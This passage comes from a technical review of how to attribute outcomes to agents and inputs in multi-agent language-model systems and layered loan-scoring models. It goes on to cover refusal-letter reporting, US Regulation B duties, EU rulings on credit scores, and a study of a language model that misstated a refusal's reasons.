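| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629 | 0.827 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481 | 0.754 |

Replacement also spread attribution more widely than removal in the hybrid layout on all four benchmarks. This pattern did not hold without a coordinator, where replacement gave the more concentrated attributions in five of the eight independent and decentralised teams. The pattern also depends on which combinations are used, because the PlanCraft result in the centralised layout reverses under leave-one-out, with 0.534 for removal and 0.387 for replacement.

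Entropy ignores the overall size of the attributions, so a high value doesn't show that all the agents matter. Six agents whose replacement changed the success rate by one point each, in either direction, would score the maximum of 1. The typical effect of a replacement was only 1.2 points, and 46% of replacements appeared to help, so some of the spread is probably noise around effects close to zero.

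An attribution from model replacement also depends on the substitute model, so it should always name the substitute. In a further PlanCraft experiment with a different team, one small substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

### Predicting a removal instead of running it

Running every combination is expensive. One run of all the removal experiments on PlanCraft cost about \$705, while having a language model predict the results cost about \$27. But the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, and most of the errors were predictions of success where the reduced team failed.

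The more capable GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Lu and colleagues also tried a detailed rubric, a round of self-criticism and a majority vote over three answers, but none consistently helped. The predictions often preserved some of the order, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 in the centralised PlanCraft teams, but the correlations were close to zero in the hybrid teams.

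The predictions were good for independent teams on LiveCodeBench, where only one agent can write code. Prediction seems to work best where the analyst needs it least, because anyone who reads the role descriptions can tell that a team without that agent will fail.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Exact Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens to compute as leave-one-out, which usually found the same important agents. Under removal, the two methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.82. When Lu and colleagues used each ranking to decide which agents to change, average success rates differed by only 0.004, compared with a typical rate of 0.38.

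Part of this agreement comes from agents that the team can't run without, since any method will rank them first. When the researchers kept the essential agent in every combination and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

Leave-one-out also fails when agents are redundant, as it did for the features in "A or B". Two of the WorkBench agents have the same role, so removing either one changes little, and the leave-one-out ranking's correlation with the Shapley ranking was only 0.10 in the decentralised team. A sensible procedure is to run leave-one-out first, then remove pairs of agents with overlapping roles. If removing both agents lowers performance much more than removing either one alone, the analysis requires Shapley values or a joint attribution for the pair.

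### Matching the intervention to the decision

An agent can be essential to a system even if improving it would help little. In the teams without a coordinator, removing the agent that writes code cut the success rate on LiveCodeBench by more than 60 points, but improving that agent's prompt raised the rate by only 2 or 3 points. Across the benchmarks, a developer who used removal to choose which agent should get a better prompt would have reached a success rate of 44.2%. Choosing by the measured effect of the new prompts gave 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values.

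Attributions may also make a poor training signal. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built a portfolio-management agent that learns how to use its memory of past decisions. Its Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) was 2.13 when they used each result directly as the reward, compared with 1.04 when they based credit partly on Shapley values and 1.49 when a language model assigned credit. They tested one noisy financial task with five random seeds, so the result may not generalize.

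The choice of outcome can change the ranking as much as the choice of intervention does. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system whose agents handle tasks such as triage, specialist advice and safety review. They replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 (27B) in one agent at a time and scored the system on 100 diagnostic questions and 200 medical ethics questions.

The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two outcomes. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would have had no reason to look at the specialist. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 8 points and accuracy by 1 point. The researchers then replaced the models behind the specialist, the triage agent and the agent that reviews the doctors' reasoning, which raised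 the ethics score by 4 points with no loss of accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The 4-point gain is only about eight ethics questions, so it needs confirming on a larger set.

### Tracing credit through one recorded run

Removing an agent changes what the other agents read, so they write different messages and the rerun may have little in common with the original. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by working from the record of a single run:

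1. Find the points in the final output that earn marks under a scoring rubric.
2. Have a language model trace each point back through the messages to the statements that support it.
3. List the smallest sets of agents whose statements are enough to support the point.
4. Compute Shapley values for a value function that awards the point's marks whenever every agent in at least one of these sets is present.

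In their example, agent A supplies background, B supplies the key evidence, C rewrites B's evidence, D summarises A and B, and E writes the answer from B's evidence. The tracing finds two supporting sets, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The method discards the larger one because B and E are enough without C. B and E then each get half the credit, and the other agents get none, however much they wrote.

The method can also handle redundancy. Suppose another agent, F, had supplied the same evidence as B, so that {B, E} and {F, E} would each be enough. The Shapley values would be ⅔ for E and ⅙ each for B and F, whereas leave-one-out by removal would give B and F zero. But the language model has to identify that either source would have been enough, and Jiang and colleagues found that missing such alternatives was a recurring error.

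The method's values provably equal the ordinary Shapley values if the outcome depends only on which agents take part, the record shows everything relevant, and neither the order of messages nor later text that hides earlier text makes a difference. The method was tested on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, with three agents that worked on separate parts of each question. Its values had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.814 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. The method needed 85.7% fewer model calls because it analysed one run instead of all seven non-empty combinations of agents.

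The researchers designed this test to satisfy the theorem's conditions, which most teams of agents violate because agents are usually meant to react to one another. Four more complex workflows had no correct attributions to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into each agent's output and measured the drop in score. The agents' traced contributions had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the drops from moderate or severe errors, and 0.61 with the drops from mild ones.

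Some agents contributed little content but could bring down the whole system when corrupted. Tracing credits an agent for what it adds to the answer, so an agent that mostly routes messages will get little credit, even if the team can't run without it. Removal has the opposite effect, giving coordinators a lot of credit. Traced credit alone is therefore not enough to show a developer where the system is vulnerable.

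To check the traced links separately, the researchers deleted the statements that supposedly supported a later statement, then reran the agent that had written the later one. This confirmed 149 of 160 links. A control edit that reworded the context but kept its meaning had almost no effect. The check shows that most of the links found were real, but it doesn't show that the method found every link.

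Different language models also traced the same runs very differently. The links found by four other models overlapped with those found by Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6% to 55%. The rankings of agents were much more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. A developer can therefore trust the ranking more than any particular trace of which agent used another's statement.

### Diagnosing a failure from its trace

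Attributing an outcome to an agent still doesn't show which step went wrong. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares feature attribution with *trace-based diagnosis*, in which a judge reads the full record of an agent's actions, tool calls and results and looks for violations of set rules. A single agent ran 50 airline customer-service tasks, and GPT-5 then checked each run against six rules without seeing the outcome.

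The clearest sign of failure was poor state tracking, where the agent's picture of the task no longer matched the facts. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with it and 73.5% of runs without it. These percentages correspond to 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28, so the exact figures are doubtful. A second benchmark had only two successes in 33 runs, too few for a useful comparison.

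The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six violations and computed SHAP values for it. Ranked by absolute SHAP value, state tracking came second and incorrect tool use third. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, which absolute values can't show. The SHAP values also explain the regression rather than the agent. They summarise which violations go with failure across many runs, but can't identify the step at which an agent lost track of a booking.

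Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that diagnosing agents requires traces, with attribution as a supplementary summary. This is reasonable, but their comparison was almost certain to favor traces, because the SHAP analysis received only six yes-or-no values per run while the judge read the full trace. They also didn't check whether correcting a flagged step would have made the run succeed. A developer can often test this by restarting the run from the corrected step, which would provide much stronger evidence than a judge's label.

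### What feature attributions can still do

Feature attribution needs a fixed list of inputs and a number to explain, and parts of a team of agents often provide both. If an agent calls a credit model as a tool, TreeSHAP or KernelSHAP can explain the score as it would if the model were used alone. An analyst can also treat everything an agent had read before one decision as the fixed list of inputs, remove one document or message at a time, and measure how the probability of the chosen action changes. Chaduvula and colleagues add that such an explanation is informative only alongside the other actions available and the state of the task at that step.

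Wrapping can still explain the whole system if the original inputs are a list of features and the outcome is a number, such as the share of runs that end in approval. Randomness makes this difficult because each share has to be estimated from many runs. If a team of agents approves an applicant in about half of its runs, estimating that share with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 runs, and computing a Shapley value requires estimates for many combinations of features.

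Propagation usually isn't possible, because the rescale rule divides by the change in a component's output, and the difference between two paragraphs of text isn't a number. Changing one feature may also lead the agents to call other tools or take more steps, so a step in the explained run may have no counterpart in the baseline run.

### Why the two levels can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying an agent's share of the outcome by an input's share of the agent's output sometimes gives the input's correct share of the outcome. In the loan example, it gives the correct −0.16 for the missed payment (80% of the credit score's −0.20), because both figures compare the same applicant with the same baseline applicant and lead to the same final number.

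The product is meaningless if the outcomes differ. Suppose removing the credit model would lower the accuracy of the bank's decisions by 5 points over a year. Multiplying those 5 points by 80% gives 4 points, but the 80% applies to one applicant's score and the 5 points to thousands of decisions.

The baselines can also differ. If the bank replaces her score of 600 with a default of 650, the credit model's attribution is −0.10, and 80% of that is −0.08. But the 80% is a share of the fall from 700 to 600. An applicant who scores 650 might have the same missed payment, which would then explain none of the difference between 650 and 600.

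The removal rule causes the same problem in a team of agents. Suppose the coordinator gets a score of 0.35 because the team can't run without it, and a bank statement accounts for half of what the coordinator wrote. Multiplying the two would give the statement 0.175, even though the coordinator would have kept the team running whatever the statement contained.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to divide an agent's credit among its messages. Each agent's credit is its Shapley value, computed with absent agents either doing nothing or following a fixed reference model. A judge then labels each message +1, 0 or −1, and these labels determine the message's share of the credit. The labels describe whether a message furthers the agent's own contribution, not whether it helps the team, so when an agent's credit is negative, its +1 messages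 receive the largest penalties. The shares add up to the agent's credit by design, but the method doesn't measure what would have happened without a particular message. The proposal is theoretical and has no experiments yet.

An analyst can multiply the attributions from the two levels only if the component passes on a number, both levels lead to the same final output, and "removing" the component means giving it the baseline features and using its output. This multiplication is the rescale rule, which has errors when the next model is nonlinear. Otherwise, the analyst should report the two sets separately, each with its own outcome and baseline.

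## Reporting the explanation of a combined decision

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant, an auditor and an engineer may all ask why, but for different purposes. The applicant may want to correct an error in her records or decide whether to apply elsewhere. She needs the main reasons, stated as facts about herself, and the rule under which they led to a refusal. The auditor has to judge whether those reasons are right, and needs the specification, the test results, the size of any error and a list of what remains unexplained. The engineer is looking for faults, and needs each component's output and the attributions that passed through it.

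One set of calculations can serve all three, but the bank can't produce it by stapling together the explanations it receives from other companies.

### Explaining the combination

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) write in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that "Composition itself requires explanation." In their example, one part of a health model computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still doesn't know whether the model adds the two factors, multiplies them or combines them some other way.

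The same gap exists in the loan system. Suppose the credit company explains that a missed payment and a short history lowered the applicant's credit score by 100 points, and the fraud company explains that the short history worsened her fraud score. The bank might add the effects of the two scores, or it might refuse anyone with a bad fraud score and ignore the credit score. The two companies' explanations would be identical in both cases, but a clean payment record would have got her the loan only in the first.

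Merry and colleagues represent a model as a graph of operations and attach a claim to each part, with evidence that the claim is true. They also require a claim, with evidence, about how the parts combine at each point where they meet. Under this scheme, an attribution such as −0.16 isn't an explanation, because it isn't a claim about how the model behaves, but it can be evidence for one. Separating claims from evidence also makes an explanation useful to different readers. A patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist can check the trials that support it.

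Merry and colleagues' worked case is PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. To explain it, they needed 12 claims about its predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about how the groups combine. PREDICT is a single regression with published coefficients, so the case doesn't show how well the method would work on opaque models from several companies. The method is also meant to explain a model for every input, which is more than one refusal requires. Explaining a single refusal still requires a statement about the combination, and that statement has to be useful as well as true. Merry and colleagues give the example of a regression with 10,000 features, for which "all the features add up" is correct but helps almost nobody.

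*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) makes a related argument that if researchers divide a neural network into the wrong parts, even perfect descriptions of those parts won't explain the whole. The paper proposes requiring the explanation built from the parts to match the one based on the whole model's behaviour. A bank can use this check by comparing propagated attributions with wrapped ones for a sample of applicants.

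### A sample report

The report below covers the invented refusal used throughout. It uses a single baseline applicant, who differs from the refused one only in payment record and length of history, so readers can check the arithmetic. A real report would use the 1,000 applicants in the specification. The version numbers and test results are also invented.

**To the applicant**

> We have declined your application. Our system estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and we decline any application with an estimate below 0.50. Yours was 0.45. The main reasons were a recent missed payment and your short credit history. We used scores from two other companies, and these reasons take both scores into account. Your estimate would have been 0.61 with a clean payment record and no other change, or 0.54 with a long credit history and no other change.

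**To the auditor**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused under cutoff rule, version 12: estimate 0.45, minimum 0.50 |
| Output explained | Bank model's estimate, before the cutoff |
| Baseline and value function | Applicant 0417, estimate 0.70; marginal |
| How the components combine | Each credit point below the baseline lowers the estimate by 0.002; the worse fraud score lowers it by 0.05; the two effects add |
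| Attributions | Missed payment −0.16, short history −0.09 |
| Check of the total | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25, which matches |
| Check of the combination | Whole system run on all four mixtures of the two applicants: 0.70, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.45, which give the same attributions |
| Sampling error | At most 1 credit point, or 0.002 in the estimate |
| Retraining | Missed payment still the main reason with 24 of 25 retrained credit models |
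| Not explained | Why the fraud model penalises short histories; whether the recorded missed payment is correct |

**To the engineer**

| Effect on the estimate | Missed payment | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the credit score (600, not 700) | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Through the fraud score | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.25 |

The letter contains no attributions, though they determined which reasons it lists and in what order. Its last two sentences, which come from running the system on altered records, are more useful to the applicant. The sampling error appears in units of the estimate because an auditor can't tell whether one credit point is a lot without knowing how the bank uses the score.

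The row on the combination matters most to the auditor. If the bank's model were nonlinear, the four runs could give different attributions from those the companies passed back, and the letter should then use the runs' results. If the other companies refuse to score mixtures of applicants, the bank can't do this check, so it should write "not done" in that row and add the combination to the list of things it hasn't explained.

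### Reasons for a refusal under US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the rule, as quoted in a BankersOnline forum post, telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's scoring system is insufficient.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Nor does the lender have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

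Some of the commentary covers decisions made in stages. If a lender scores an application and a person then reviews it, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If a borderline score sent the application to the reviewer, who refused it, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact triggered an automatic refusal, such as the applicant being a minor, the lender must disclose that fact, and even accurate attributions for the bank model's estimate would not be a substitute.

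The CFPB also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These are two different baselines, and they can put the reasons in a different order. Here is an invented scorecard with two factors:

| | Payment record | Length of history | Total points |
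|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 30 | 75 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on payment record and 25 behind on length of history. Compared with everyone, she is 25 points behind on payment record and 20 behind on length of history. With two factors, the lender would probably disclose both, but with 20, the choice of comparison group can determine which ones the lender lists in the letter.

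On a scorecard like this, the shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, because the score is a sum of points. An opaque model has no separate points for each factor. The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but doesn't define similarity for a model without such points. Computing Shapley values against one of the two accepted groups is a sensible extension, but choosing this method may not settle the legal question.

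### A bought score and the lender's duty

The bank must explain a refusal even when the decisive score comes from a separate credit company. ECOA's requirements apply only to creditors, according to a CFPB circular on refusal notices (Federal Register, 2024). The credit company therefore has no duty under ECOA to explain the bank's refusal, and the bank needs a contract that entitles it to attributions from the credit company. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

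Under FCRA, the bank must also disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB commentary, listing only these factors in the letter doesn't satisfy ECOA. The main reason for a refusal can differ from the main reason for a low credit score. In the loan example, the missed payment accounts for 80 of the 100 lost credit points, so it's the main reason for the low score. If the fraud score had lowered the estimate by 0.15 instead of 0.05, the short history would have an attribution of −0.19 and the missed payment −0.16. The short history would then be the main reason for the refusal, even though it lowered the credit score less than the missed payment did.

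The commentary doesn't expressly cover a lender's model that takes another model's score as an input. In its closest example, a lender that refuses an application because a credit report reveals overdue debts must name the debts, not just the report. By the same reasoning, a bank should trace a low score back to the facts behind it. A literal-minded bank could argue that the only factors it scored were "credit score" and "fraud score", but the example counts against that reading.

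Attributions alone therefore don't satisfy Regulation B. They can help the bank choose the reasons only if they explain the whole decision in terms of the original features. The bank still has to word each reason accurately and disclose any automatic rule.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB had issued two circulars on this duty. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms, and a law firm concluded from it, in a commentary on JD Supra, that lenders who use other companies' models remain responsible for complying with ECOA. The second, circular 2023-03, explains who ECOA and FCRA apply to, but it mainly covers the proper use of the sample refusal forms in Regulation B.

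Neither is in effect. The CFPB withdrew both, along with 65 other documents, on 12 May 2025 (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn when it last updated its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* on 2 April 2026.

The CFPB gave three reasons. It now issues guidance only where that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back its own enforcement, and it sees no reason to keep documents that were never binding. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) says the bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents in its notice. That is too generous, because the bureau claims there that much of its past guidance conflicted with the statutes. But it doesn't identify any specific error in either of these circulars.

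The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B, and the official commentary isn't among the 67 withdrawn documents. A lender that can't give specific reasons still breaks the rule, although the CFPB is less likely to pursue the lender. According to the notice, state attorneys general and other federal regulators also have enforcement powers.

### Who explains a score in Europe

European law places more of the burden on the company that produces the score. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), which concerned a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if the lender draws strongly on it. In that case, the rules on automated decisions apply to the agency even though the lender makes the final decision.

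In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

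A list of attributions fits this standard poorly because it doesn't show how the output would change if the data changed. The last two sentences of the sample letter fit it better. But an explanation from the credit company would cover only the credit score, so even a good one wouldn't tell the applicant how the bank had combined that score with the fraud score.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it, which in the loan example is the bank, for an explanation. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so it isn't obvious how far the bank would have to trace effects through the fraud score. The Act takes effect in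 stages and lawmakers have been revising the timetable for high-risk systems, so a lender should check the current text for when this right applies.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods would be appropriate under Article 86, because by their standard such explanations are uninformative for complex models. The Article may require less, since a person can learn the main elements of one decision without learning much about the rest of the model. Attributions alone would still be insufficient, because they don't describe the system's role in the decision, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled the estimate.

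### When a language model writes the letter

Somebody has to turn the attributions into sentences, and lenders are considering language models for the job. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a complete system of this kind, built on 32,581 public loan records. Four boosted-tree models and a neural network each predict default, and a small neural network combines their predictions. The researchers then explained decisions in four steps:

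1. They wrapped the whole ensemble and computed SHAP values for 100 applicants, using 200 training records as the baseline.
2. They ran LIME on 50 applicants.
3. They rescaled both sets of scores to a common range and averaged them.
4. They gave the four highest-ranked factors, with signs, to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, and asked for two or three sentences.

The first step is right, but the wrapping starts too late, because the second most important input, the loan grade, is itself a component output. It is an internal rating that depends partly on the applicant's credit history. A record of past default ranks only 16th of the 17 inputs, since most of its influence reaches the ensemble through the grade. The researchers warn that a refusal letter could omit past defaults and still describe the model accurately, yet mislead the applicant about the decision.

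The inputs include separate columns for renting and owning a home, so SHAP can create impossible applicants who both rent and own their home. Treating home ownership as one feature would avoid this and stop a letter from listing the same fact twice.

The third step is the most damaging. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP, and the researchers concede that averaging rankings this different doesn't produce a consensus. There is also no correct total to check the averages against.

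The fourth step then discarded more information. On average, the top four factors carried 72% of an applicant's total absolute attribution. Income's attribution was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest, so a language model that relies on general knowledge about income will often get the sign wrong.

The researchers checked one letter in detail. The applicant was 34, rented her home, earned \$92,000 and wanted to borrow \$92,000 for a business venture. The ensemble estimated her risk of default at 94%.

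| Factor | Averaged attribution | Phi-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named. One of these, age, was in the applicant's profile but not among the four factors Phi-2 was supposed to use. The text also left out the size of the loan, which was the obvious reason and had by far the largest attribution. Falsely stating that age counted against her could also cause legal trouble, since US law restricts how lenders use age.

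The researchers acknowledge that a single letter can't show how often such errors occur. A newer model might make fewer of them. But this letter was wrong even though the prompt included the signs and told the model to explain the factors supplied, so careful instructions don't guarantee a correct letter. The settings removed all randomness, so the system would produce the same wrong letter every time.

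They propose three automatic checks on the finished text:

- Every factor in the text must be on the list that the model received.
- Every stated direction must match the sign of the attribution.
- The factor with the largest attribution must appear.

Any of the three checks would have blocked this letter. But they compare the text only with the attributions, so a letter can pass all three and still be wrong about the system. A lender with several models should run them against attributions for the whole decision, and confirm that the letter names the rule that applied and doesn't give a bare score as a reason.

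A US lender may not need a language model to explain a refusal. Regulation B lets the lender name a factor without describing its effect, so a fixed phrase for each feature is enough. Using a phrase such as "length of credit history" also avoids misstating the direction of the effect. The researchers recommend falling back on a fixed template when a check fails.

They also tested the ensemble's own reliability and published the poor results along with the good ones.

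| Test | Result | Limit they had set |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (gap between predicted and actual default rates) | 0.117 | Below 0.05 |
| Average change in predicted risk after a 1% change to the inputs | 0.078 | Below 0.05 |
| Variation in attributions among similar applicants, relative to the mean | 1.15 | None |
| Difference in error rates between groups | 0.064 | Below 0.10 |

The paper counts three failures in four tests, but only three of the tests had a limit, and the ensemble failed two of those. The pass on group differences is weak evidence of fairness because the groups were based on loan grade, income and debt, and the data do not include race or sex. The second failure directly affects explanations, because if a 1% change in the inputs moves the predicted risk by nearly eight percentage points, a letter based on a slightly wrong income figure may give the wrong reasons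 even when the attributions are exact.

### Using interpretable components instead

Rudin (2019) argues that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use models that people can read directly. As Günther and colleagues quote her, post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She argues in part that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This objection is strong against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one, but weaker against Shapley values, which are exact answers to a narrow question, although readers often take them to answer a broader one.

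A system like the loan example would be much easier to explain if its components were readable. If the credit, fraud and bank models were all scorecards that add up points, the bank could trace each lost point to a feature without sampling, and propagated attributions would be exact. The bank would still have to explain how the models combine, because propagated attributions can be misleading even with simple components if the last model is nonlinear, as in the $|A - B|$ example.

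People usually reply that readable models are less accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gives some figures from 6,517 test applications, 1,422 of which ended in default.

| Model | Defaults missed | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked ensemble | 364 | 40 |
| Random forest | 370 | 44 |
| Logistic regression | 473 | 570 |

Replacing the ensemble with logistic regression would have meant rejecting 530 more applicants who repaid, which is a large sacrifice for readable coefficients. But the researchers didn't try other readable models, such as small decision trees or scorecards with curved effects, so the table doesn't show that a readable model has to be this much worse. The table is better evidence against the stacking. A random forest would have missed only six more defaults and rejected only four more good applicants than the ensemble. It isn't readable either,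 but an analyst can compute exact attributions for it with TreeSHAP, without wrapping six models and sampling.

Rudin's advice is hardest to follow when the model belongs to someone else. A bank that buys a credit score can't replace the model behind it, and may have no readable alternative that covers the same borrowers. But the bank can still choose its own final model. If that model is linear in the two scores and the bank explains its output before the cutoff is applied, it can pass attributions back exactly, as long as the other companies' attributions are exact. When the bank next negotiates with those companies, it can also ask for the right to have mixtures of applicants scored, so that it can check the attributions they send.
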